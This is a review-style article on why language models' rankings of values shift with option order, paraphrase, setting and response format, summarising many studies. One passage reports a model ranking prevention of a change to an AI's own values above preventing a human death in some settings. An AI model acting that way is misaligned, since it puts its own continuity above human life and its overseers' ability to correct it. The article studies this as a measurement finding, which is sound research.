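The position term is the same in every row, but swapping the items changes the result by 46 percentage points when they are equal and by only 4 when the gap is 4. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the position term has the most effect when the items are close. When the better item is listed second, it is chosen less than half the time only if the gap is smaller than the position term. Pairs like honesty and kindness probably have gaps that small.

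Order also affects accuracy on questions with a right answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on over 14,000 four-option exam questions, running the full set once for each slot with the correct answer always in that slot. When the prompt simply asked for the answer, accuracy differed between the best and worst slots by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B's difference grew to 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved examples. When a model can answer a question correctly, it scores the correct option well above the others, so moving that option rarely changes its answer.

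These results should not reassure anyone who asks a leading model to rank values, because there is no known answer to keep its choice stable. Differences between slots can also be small in one language and large in another. When a prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied between slots by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also concludes that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. The evidence from the summaries is less direct. Zarei and colleagues expected the pairs on which a judge gave inconsistent verdicts to be more alike than the rest, but found hardly any difference. Textual similarity averaged 0.876 for the inconsistent pairs and 0.868 for the consistent ones.

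Similar wording is a weak indicator of similar quality. One summary can match another almost word for word but leave out the main finding, and two very different summaries can be equally good. Zarei and colleagues suggest that nearly all their pairs were close in quality, since every summary was competent and about equally long, and that the judges relied on position when they found little else to distinguish the summaries. This is plausible, but they had no separate measure of quality to test it. A direct test would estimate the quality gap in each pair from repeated answers in both orders, then check whether judges contradict themselves more often when the gap is small.

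### From pairs to whole lists

In a list, each item has many possible positions and many possible neighbours, so a single position term is no longer enough. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, study models that read several documents in one prompt and give each a score for relevance. They split the score into two parts:

f(x, π) = μ(x) + δ(x, π)

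Here x is the question with its set of items, and π is the presentation order. The first part, μ, is the average score over all orders. The remainder, δ, depends on the order and averages to zero.

Suppose a model scores kindness at 0.70 in one order and 0.50 in another, and honesty at 0.64 and 0.62. If these are the only two orders, kindness averages 0.60, with remainders of +0.10 and −0.10, and honesty averages 0.63, with remainders of +0.01 and −0.01. The first order ranks kindness above honesty even though honesty has the higher average. A remainder changes the ranking only when it is large compared with the difference between the averages, so items with nearly equal averages are again the most likely to switch places.

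To summarise the effect on the ranking, Frohmann and colleagues shuffle the items ten times, compute Kendall's tau for every pair of resulting rankings, and convert the average into an index:

τ-PSI = (1 − mean τ) / 2

The index is the average share of item pairs that two of the rankings put in opposite orders, so it is 0 if every order of the items produces the same ranking and 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. Qwen3-4B, without training for the task, had an index of 0.298 over 18 collections of search results, so reshuffling the same documents reversed about 30% of the pairs in its ranking on average.

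The team trained five versions of this model to score documents. Their rankings were almost equally good, differing by at most 0.010 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well relevant documents fill the top ten places. The team then kept only the documents that scored above a cutoff, as a search system might. After a reshuffle, the sets of documents kept had an average overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 0.66 for the least stable version and 0.84 for the most stable.

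When the question was repeated with the documents in the same order, the second run kept 98.5% of the documents kept in the first, so chance is not the main cause. The quality measure doesn't detect the problem because it depends only on the order of the top ten, and swapping two equally relevant documents there doesn't lower it. A cutoff applies to the scores, so a slight shift can remove a document just above it. GPT-5.4 produced better rankings than any of the five trained versions, yet its kept sets overlapped by only 0.71 across presentation orders. Part of that difference is due to chance, since GPT-5.4 does not give exactly the same grades even when the order stays the same.

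Position alone explains only a small part of the remainder. The researchers divided each list of 100 documents into five groups of 20, one group per prompt, so a shuffle changed a document's slot, its group and the other documents in its prompt. In the untrained model, slot and group number together explained less than a fifth of the variation in a document's score. The rest is consistent with an influence from the other documents in the prompt, though it may include other interactions. For example, a moderately relevant document might score higher among poor documents than among good ones.

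Renaming the numbered markers in front of the documents also changed the scores. Early slots received somewhat higher scores on average, but this did not give early documents a general advantage in the final rankings of any of the 18 collections. A ranking can therefore depend heavily on presentation order without favoring any particular position.

### Why an even spread across positions does not prove consistency

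A common way to check for position bias is to count how often the item in each position in the question is ranked first. If there are five items and position has no effect, the item in each position should rank first 20% of the time.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested how the order of the answers affected GPT-5.2's rankings. GPT-5.2 ranked five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. Across these 15,000 rankings, an answer's chance of coming first ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4%, depending on its position in the prompt.

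Such an even spread suggests that no position is favoured on average, but the rankings could still be unrelated to one another. A judge that ignored the answers and returned a random order would give each position 20% of the wins in the long run. So would a judge that favoured the first position on half of the questions and the last on the other half, if it treated the middle positions evenly, because the counts combine all the questions and opposite effects cancel out.

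In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, rank 25 films or books for a user, presented in 20 different orders. They derived the rankings from token probabilities instead of sampled text, so the differences between rankings came from the order of the items.

Without correction, Llama-3.2-3B placed films from late positions in its top five more often than films from early ones, but its rankings under different orders still had an average tau of 0.64. The researchers then applied STELLA, a method that estimates a model's position bias in advance and corrects for it. This made the spread across positions flatter, and the model put a film that the user went on to watch or rate into the top five in 59% of cases instead of 56%. However, tau fell to 0.12, which is close to no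 agreement. The ranking had become almost entirely dependent on the shuffle, which the other two measures did not reveal.

Sana and colleagues also report how well the rankings agreed. When the same five answers were presented in different orders, the rankings had an average tau of 0.78, which means that about 89% of pairs kept their order. The two studies used different models and lists of different lengths, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.12 doesn't measure how much better GPT-5.2 is. Both studies found a fairly even spread across positions, so the spread alone could not have revealed the difference in agreement. Sana and colleagues reshuffled the answers every time and never repeated an order, so the remaining 11% of pairs may have reversed because of the new order, chance, or both.

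## How rewording and surrounding context change the ranking

People who repeat a ranking experiment often change the request as well as the order of the items. They may paraphrase the question without changing its meaning, for example from "Which of these values matters most to you?" to "Of these values, which is the most important to you?" They may choose a word that shifts the meaning slightly, such as "endorse" instead of "prefer". Or they may keep the question and change only the context, for example by asking for a school essay or telling the model to answer as a nurse. All of these can change a ranking, but usually by very different amounts.

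### How a new wording reorders the items

A language model computes its scores from all the text in front of it, so any change to the text can change every score. Let s be an item's score under the plain question, and d the amount by which the new text raises or lowers it. If A leads B under the plain question, B overtakes A only when

d_B − d_A > s_A − s_B

If a change in wording or context raises the scores of A and B equally, their order stays the same. If A is ahead, a change that slightly favours B reverses their order only when A's lead is smaller than that shift.

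A paraphrase replaces words that have little to do with any particular item, so its effects should be small and hard to predict. The word "endorse" shifts the criterion slightly towards values that someone could defend in public. A new setting introduces an audience and a purpose, and some items suit that purpose better than others. This table uses invented scores to show the difference.

| Value | Plain question | Paraphrase | "Endorse" | Speech to army recruits |
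|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Kindness | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Loyalty | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.20 | 1.50 |

The paraphrase puts kindness first, although no score moves by more than 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the chance that the model picks honesty over kindness falls from 51% to 49%. At a temperature of zero, the same change makes the model switch from always picking honesty to always picking kindness. Loyalty would have to gain 1.70 on honesty to rank first. That is far more than the paraphrase changes any score, but the speech to recruits produces a gain of well over 1.70.

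### Moral dilemmas with new labels

One study asked language models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and compared their preferences with people's. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, later repeated the test on LLaMa2-7B-chat with 50,000 dilemmas and got virtually the same results. When they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's apparent preferences almost entirely reversed, including those about age, sex and the number of lives saved.

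With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, so the change in its answers did not reflect a new preference about whom to save. The original dilemmas were also unbalanced, because Case 1 saved the larger group about three times as often as Case 2 did. A bias towards Case 1 therefore looked like a preference for saving more lives, and a bias towards (B) looked like a preference for saving fewer.

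Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of dilemmas and tested four open models on several small changes to the prompt. The table gives the share of valid answers that differed from the answer to the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | LLaMa2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMa3-8B | LLaMa3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Double bars between sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
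| "Respond with one word only" turned into a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| "Better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |

The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some of these differences must be due to chance, but there is no control that repeats the same question unchanged to measure how many. For LLaMa3.1-70B, four unrelated changes (the double bars, a different separator, the changed question and a ban on starting the answer with "I") each altered 11% to 12% of answers. Such similar rates suggest that the model might have changed about that many answers even if the prompt had stayed the same. Only the new labels and the changes that swapped the options or their labels clearly altered more.

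Across all 16 versions of the prompt, which included those swaps, LLaMa3.1-70B gave the same answer to only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The share can be low even when each version changes few answers. If each of the 15 new versions independently changed 11% of answers, only 17% of the dilemmas would keep the same answer throughout.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. But close calls would produce much of the same inconsistency, and the models were highly accurate when one option killed people and the other spared them. Their conclusion does seem fair for LLaMa2-7B-chat, because its answers depended mainly on the label. The rewording tests did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and all the models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

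Even then, larger models could be fairly steady on ordinary questions of value. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found that large models were at least as consistent across paraphrases as human participants. The models were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving. Later results on paraphrases mostly agree. In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' survey of worldviews, for example, rewording hardly affected the models' average scores.

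### Whether the scoring causes the changes

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording arises when the scoring program misreads an answer that hasn't changed. They gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 prompt templates for each test, and compared two ways of scoring the answers. The first used the customary rules, which compare the probabilities of the answer options or extract an answer in a fixed format. The second used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which saw the correct answer and decided whether the model's answer meant the same thing.

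On the science test ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual rules, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with these rules and half a point with the judge. Hua and colleagues also ranked four open models by accuracy under each template. The average correlation between these rankings rose from 0.30 with the rules to 0.92 with the judge.

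The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a harder science test. There the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still depended a good deal on the template. Adding three stronger commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, but a ranking is easier to reproduce when some of the models' scores are far apart.

Human annotators then checked a sample of answers from one model per test. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling does not explain those changes.

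These rankings order models by accuracy, whereas a ranking of values comes from the model itself and has no answer key. A judge can still help establish which value the model chose. In Maiti and Chowdhury's study of news categories, for example, one paraphrase left most of Llama-3-8B's answers unusable. Counting every unusable answer as a changed one would greatly overstate the paraphrase's effect on the categories.

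Discarding unusable answers can also distort comparisons between wordings. LLaMa2-7B-chat did not clearly choose a case in 20% of the original dilemmas, often because it declined to choose between deaths. If a new wording makes a model refuse a different set of dilemmas, its measured average preferences can change even if its preference in each dilemma stays the same.

Bad parsing is unlikely to explain most of the flips in Oh and Demberg's table, because they counted a change only when a model gave a valid answer to both versions. Better scoring can match "Kindness." with "I would choose kindness", but a switch from kindness to honesty would still count as a change.

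### Fifty ways to ask for a preference

A model may reasonably change its answer when rewording changes the question's meaning, but experimenters often treat such wordings as interchangeable. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. Many are near-paraphrases at best, such as which name the model would "endorse", "champion", "fancy" or "put first", or which has the "greater intrinsic value".

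The team used the 50 versions to have five models compare numbers, first names and invented city names, with 200 pairs of each kind shown in both orders. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B. They shared some odd but consistent preferences: they chose the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time, and most favored names with soft, round sounds (the "bouba" of the title, not the spiky "kiki").

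The apparent strength of these preferences depended on the wording. When asked which item it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly named the one that came first alphabetically or, for numbers, the smaller one, which goes against the usual preference for larger numbers. The model seems to have treated the question as a request to sort, which is a fair reading of "put first". Most effects of wording had no such obvious explanation. Commands such as "Please indicate which of these two names you lean towards" also seemed to increase the preference for the item shown first, compared with other versions, so a new wording can change a model's position bias as well as its scores for the items.

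The wording mattered more for some models than for others. It accounted for 20% of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between numbers and 16% in its choices between cities, but at most 5% for any kind of choice Gemini 3 Flash made. When Gemini 3 Flash chose between numbers or between names, the effect of wording was statistically indistinguishable from sampling noise.

Blumer and colleagues also measured how well the choices fit a single order. They looked for the order that agreed with as many choices as possible, then counted the choices that still contradicted it. Every circular triad leaves at least one such choice. This analysis used an earlier dataset, in which the model compared every pair in both presentation orders.

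| Choices that the best-fitting order contradicts | Names | Numbers | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all 50 wordings | 7% | 17% | 9% |
| Most consistent single wording | 10%* | 0.2% | – |
| Least consistent single wording | 28% | about 33% | – |

*Leaving out one wording that made the model choose names almost entirely by alphabetical order.

For names, "Which one would you personally endorse?" was one of the two least consistent wordings. For numbers, the least consistent was "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" and the most consistent was "put first", at 0.2%. The "put first" wording produced a nearly perfect ranking because it turned a question of taste into a sorting task. A researcher who picks the wording with the fewest contradictions may therefore measure something other than taste.

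The contradictions also do not show that the model's preferences are circular. When position decides a pair, the model picks a different name in each presentation order, so one of its two choices contradicts any ranking. If that happened with 56% of the pairs, 28% of the choices would be contradictions even without circular preferences. Chance adds contradictions too, because the model answered each version of a question only once per presentation order. Pooling the 50 wordings averages out much of this random variation and probably some of the position bias, which may be why the majority vote does better than most single wordings.

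### The same question in a different setting

Researchers already knew by 2024 that settings and roles can change how a model ranks items. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 models hold short conversations about topics unrelated to values, such as chess, grammar or a joke, and then gave them a questionnaire on ten personal values. The order of the values correlated at 0.84 between topics for the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and at 0.17 for LLaMa-2-70b without chat training.

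Assigning a model a role can change its ranking by design. A model that ranks obedience higher after being told to play a rule-follower is following the instruction. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as a person with a particular name, background or guiding value, such as obeying all rules and laws. How well the models' value rankings matched people's depended on the kind of role.

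A setting that assigns no character can have a similar effect, which is more surprising. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026) with 15 countries and five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models compared the countries in pairs on six traits. Four are matters of taste (better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture), while the other two, democracy and life expectancy, can be checked against published data.

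Each question had a plain version and four versions with a setting, in which the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A line before the question gave the setting, and a line after the options instructed the model to reason within it before choosing. Every model answered every pair 20 times in each of the five versions and both presentation orders, for a total of 126,000 answers per model.

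For each model and trait, the team compared the choices in every two settings, making 300 comparisons in all. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Llama-3.1-8B had the fewest differences, 15 out of 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most, 33 out of 60. This does not prove that Claude's preferences moved furthest, because a shift of a given size is easier to detect when the answers are otherwise steady. In four of the five settings, Claude's choices changed less often than any other model's when the order of the countries was reversed.

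The study best separates the effect of wording from the effect of setting in a further test on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers kept each setting but paraphrased the lines that set it up, so that "writing" a Reddit post became "composing" one. They could then compare the effects of new wording and a new setting on the same model.

| Llama-3.3-70B | New wording, same setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
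| Comparisons in which a country's rank moved significantly | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| The same, for the four matters of taste | 11.7% | 45.0% |
| The same, for democracy and life expectancy | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Average correlation between rankings (Spearman's rho) | 0.985 | 0.924 |
| Average shift per country, in places | 0.36 | 1.03 |

The last row exaggerates the contrast because the average shift of 1.03 places covers only the matters of taste, while the 0.36 covers all six traits. The correlations are more reliable for this comparison. Even on the matters of taste alone, the paper's correlations for the new wording average 0.98, still well above 0.924.

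Chance probably explains a good part of the 0.36. When the team ran the original wording again at temperatures between 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 1, countries moved by about 0.2 places on average. The test used only one model and one mild paraphrase per setting, and a bolder rewording might change the ranking more. But the differences between settings also appeared under the new wording, so they do not depend on a particular phrase. They appeared again when the model had to choose without writing any reasons.

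The direction of the change was partly predictable. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini had found a bias towards the Global North, or richer countries such as France and Japan. Trhlik and colleagues measured this bias as the average rank of their eight Southern countries minus that of their seven Northern ones. On the matters of taste, Llama-3.3-70B ranked Northern countries an average of 2.7 places higher than Southern ones under the plain question, but only 0.7 places higher in a video script. Relative to each model's average, the plain question shifted the ranking towards the North and the video script shifted it towards the South in all five models.

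The plain question is therefore one more setting, and in this case its ranking is near one end of the range. A baseline ranking is still the right comparison for other answers, but it isn't a reliable guide to the model's average opinion.

In a second experiment, the same models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in various parts of the world, sums of money, animals saved and nuclear war. The overall order was very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. World events, which include extremes such as nuclear war, moved least. Animals and human lives moved most, by about three places on average.

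Trhlik and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an objective standard for comparing such outcomes. Near-ties in the scores would have the same effect. A death prevented in one region probably scores close to a death prevented in another, and both score far above the loss of a small sum of money, so a small shift in scores can reorder the regions without changing the rest of the list. They do not separate the two explanations, which would require comparing the gap between each pair's scores with how often the pair's order reverses.

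Some of the reversals could mislead safety researchers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did the same in two regions when writing a video script, and in no regions in the other three settings. A researcher who used only the plain question would have reported that this model puts human life first everywhere.

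It remains unclear why the model's answers change in these experiments. A model that names Brazil in a video script and Switzerland when asked the plain question may have different preferences in the two settings, or it may be guessing which country would please each audience. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these explanations. The distinction may not matter much for predicting what the model will write in a given setting, but it matters a great deal for saying what the model values.

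## How ratings, pairwise choices and free answers yield different rankings

A researcher can get a model's ranking of five values in several ways. The model can rate each value from 1 to 6, pick one value from each pair, or give advice on a problem in its own words, which the researcher then searches for the values it appeals to. These methods can produce different rankings from the same model and values.

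A model rates one item at a time, so it can give honesty and kindness a 6 each. A pairwise choice requires it to pick one over the other. Free answers show which considerations it raises without being given a list. A model may rate loyalty highly when asked about it but never mention it otherwise.

Ratings can hide real differences between answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of answer pairs tied. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it almost always picked one, even though the prompt allowed a tie. Direct comparison also identified the better answer more reliably than separate scores.

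Pairwise choices can also suggest differences that barely exist. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. The model still picked winners when it had to choose, but on many questions with nearly equal scores, the winner changed from run to run.

### The same situations in three formats

Rankings from a study that uses ratings and one that uses choices may differ because the studies use different items. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving models the same 5,144 situations in every format. The situations come from four collections, which include everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. Each situation has two or five ready-made responses. The team tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Twenty used chat models and 15 used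 base models without chat training. All the models were open and had up to about 35 billion parameters.

In the rating format, the model received one response and chose one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the choice format, it received two responses, in both orders, and picked the one closer to what it would do or endorse. In the free format, it wrote what should be done and why, with no responses provided. Software then scored the texts on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which gave each configuration a ranking of the values in each format.

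Rankings from ratings and pairwise choices had a median correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for ratings and free answers and 0.50 for choices and free answers. Correlations varied widely across configurations, ranging from −0.38 to 0.95 for ratings and choices.

The configurations also filled in a standard 40-item values questionnaire, whose items are unrelated to the situations. The table gives the average rank of six of the ten values.

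| Value | Questionnaire | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Some of these differences may come from the models rather than the format, because base models often gave unusable answers and each column averages a different set of configurations. Universalism, a concern for all people and for nature, shows how free text can change a rank. It ranks ninth because the software found it in only 4.5% of free answers, though those answers nearly always supported it.

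The scoring probably makes free answers look more different than they are. Ratings and choices use the same ready-made responses, so a mistake in scoring a response affects both rankings and makes them more similar. Free answers are new texts with their own scoring mistakes, and the software detected no values in 47% of them. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat the comparison of value rankings as exploratory.

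Their comparison of ratings with choices on single pairs is better evidence because it needs no value scores. A pair counts as 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings tied. Random choices would average 0.5. All 17 configurations with usable data scored above that in all four collections. The ten that passed every check for coverage, statistical significance and consistency across collections had a median score of 0.73.

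That score could mean that the model contradicted its ratings in 27% of pairs and never gave a tie, or that 54% of pairs tied and the model never contradicted itself. Ties are probably common with only six phrases to choose from, so the true rate of contradiction is likely well below 27%. Of the other 25 configurations, 18 gave too few usable answers to test and seven missed at least one of the checks, so they are not evidence of inconsistency.

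The team then had each model choose between its own free answer and the ready-made responses. Each configuration's score was the share of comparisons in which the model's own answer won in both orders, minus the share in which the ready-made response won in both orders. All 17 configurations with enough data had positive scores, from 0.51 to 0.93, with a median of 0.79. In the median configuration, the model's own answer therefore won in both orders in at least 79% of comparisons.

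This apparently strong link between free text and choice doesn't show that the two express the same values, because models often preferred their own answer even when its value profile differed from that of their choices. A free answer may also win because it gives both an action and a reason, while many of the ready-made responses only name an action. A comparison with free answers from other models would help separate these explanations.

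Option order also affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second, and the first option's share of choices ranged from 39% to 66%.

In the paper's worked example, GLM-4.7-Flash responded to a situation involving divorce. It gave its highest rating, an average of 4.5 out of 6, to response 3, which recommends personal growth and a support network. In pairwise choices, it preferred response 1 to each of the other four responses in both orders. Its free answer recommended consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources to "regain control".

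Response 1 won every time, which shows that option order did not decide the result, but at temperature zero even a small lead can produce a win every time. Across all situations, the model's top value was stimulation in ratings, self-direction in choices and security in free answers. Only 53% of its choices were usable, so the self-direction result is the least certain.

The order of items in free text is not a ranking either. Blumer and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash invent a list of city names, which it grouped by themes such as seasons or compass directions. When models later compared the names in pairs, they generally preferred names from later themes, but within a theme they tended to prefer the earlier names. Anyone who reads a model's unprompted list of values as an order of importance assumes that models list what they prefer first, which this result contradicts, at least for city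 names.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Suppose a model can have a 90% chance of $10 or a 30% chance of $30, each worth $9 on average. If it chooses the safer gamble but sets a higher selling price for the riskier one, its choice and its prices rank them in opposite orders. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this pattern, called preference reversal, in people in the 1970s.

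A preregistered experiment tested for it in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of this kind, and the models chose between the gambles and priced each one in separate conversations, ten times per question. If p is the share of choices that go to the safer gamble and q is the chance that its price is the higher one, with ties split evenly, then

inconsistency = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

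If p and q are both 0.8, chance alone produces 32% inconsistency. The lowest possible rate of conflict for two given shares is |p − q|, which is zero here. The table shows averages across the four models for the main version of the prompt, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the safer gamble, prices the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
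| Chooses the riskier gamble, prices the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Smallest possible inconsistency | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Random error should not favour one direction so heavily. The reversals were also rare in eight control pairs where one gamble was plainly better, so the models could compare gambles when there was no trade-off.

One explanation is that the payoff counts for more when the question asks for a price, because both are in dollars, while the chance of winning counts for more in a choice. The models may also have learned the pattern from published accounts of the human experiments. A third explanation comes from research on people. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) finds similar reversals between how people choose among delayed payments and how they value them, and attributes these to the difficulty of comparing options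 that have different advantages.

Two formats can produce answers too far apart to be explained by a close call. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) had models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote every time, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When asked instead for the most a household should pay, it gave median answers ranging from $575 to $1,650, although this household earned $100,000. The votes may reflect a bias towards "yes", since the prompt always listed "No" first. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did vote no as the tax rose, but they were not asked the open question, so it is unknown whether their answers agree across the two formats.

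### Ratings and rankings under paraphrase

Rankings may be more stable than ratings when the wording changes. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models judge how strongly short texts express a value, such as achievement, on a scale from −10 to 10. The models scored each text in one method and ranked small sets of texts, mostly pairs, in the other. A Plackett–Luce model then converted the rankings to the same scale.

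| | Ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Average change after a paraphrase, in points | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which models disagreed about whether the score was positive or negative | 48% | 29% |
| Pairs of texts in the same order as in human annotations | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Two models can order texts the same way by how strongly they express a value, even if one model gives higher ratings overall, and rankings keep only that order. But each text's ranking score also combines many comparisons, so part of its stability may come from averaging.

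These results concern values that models detect in other people's texts, so they do not show that a model's own priorities, which have no right answer, are steadier when it ranks them.

### Stated priorities and the priorities behind decisions

Researchers can also ask a model what matters most to it and compare the answer with its decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four models, each with and without thinking mode, choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, which for the drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. With each choice, the model also named the attribute that had mattered most.

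Freedman and Toni estimated the weight of each attribute from 400 problems per topic and used it to predict choices on 100 new ones:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is how many levels option A is ahead on attribute i, and βᵢ is that attribute's weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and drug A is one level ahead on efficacy and two on safety. Efficacy then contributes 1.5 and safety 2, so safety influences this choice more even though efficacy has the larger weight.

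The formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named matched the formula's in only 61.0% of cases. Many of the mismatches occurred when the two leading attributes contributed almost equally. The model and the formula differed in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% of cases where one attribute contributed much more than the other. Some other mismatches may have occurred because a model named the attribute it generally weights most, such as efficacy in the example, rather than the one that decided the case.

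To test which account was more accurate, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The model's decisions are therefore a better guide to what influenced the choice than its statement, though the named attribute often mattered too.

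The answers that a prompt allows also affect how well a model's stated values match its decisions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract and then decide 3,000 dilemmas in which those values conflict. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation close to zero or below for many models, because they then made too few clear choices to rank the values.

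### One preference or different ones

The formats may measure the same preference with different errors, or they may measure different things. If the errors are random and independent, the correlation between two rankings is approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

where R is the reliability of each format, meaning how well its ranking correlates with a second one from fresh items of the same kind. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, two formats that measure exactly the same preference would show a correlation of only 0.57. STONIC's correlations of 0.43 and 0.50 with free answers are therefore compatible with a single preference if the scoring of free text is unreliable enough.

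Several results support this first reading for ratings and choices. In *TrustJudge* (2025), Wang, Song and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores for texts conflicted with its pairwise verdicts in 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where the scores tied but the verdict named a clear winner. Using a finer scale and averaging over the model's possible scores reduced this to 14.9%, so rounding caused part of the conflict. Mahajan and colleagues also found that agreement improved when models no longer had to pick a winner in weak comparisons. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters, and ratings and forced choices showed largely the same links between personality and behaviour.

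The same reading is harder to defend when comparing questionnaires with ordinary writing. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked ten values for eight open models, using questionnaires and the probabilities each model assigned to various responses to real users' questions. The rankings from a 40-item and a 21-item questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but correlations of only 0.31 and 0.28 with the ranking from probabilities. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.74, then under the formula both kinds of ranking can reflect a single preference only if the probability ranking has a reliability of about 0.13, which is so low that the ranking would be almost useless as a measure.

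It might be that unreliable, because responses that express the same value did not receive similar probabilities. But Song and colleagues found that questionnaire items make it obvious which value they measure, and that models answered less consistently when the items were reworded to hide this. The questionnaire may therefore partly measure which answer a model recognises as desirable. In people, though, questionnaire scores did help predict which of the responses they identified with.

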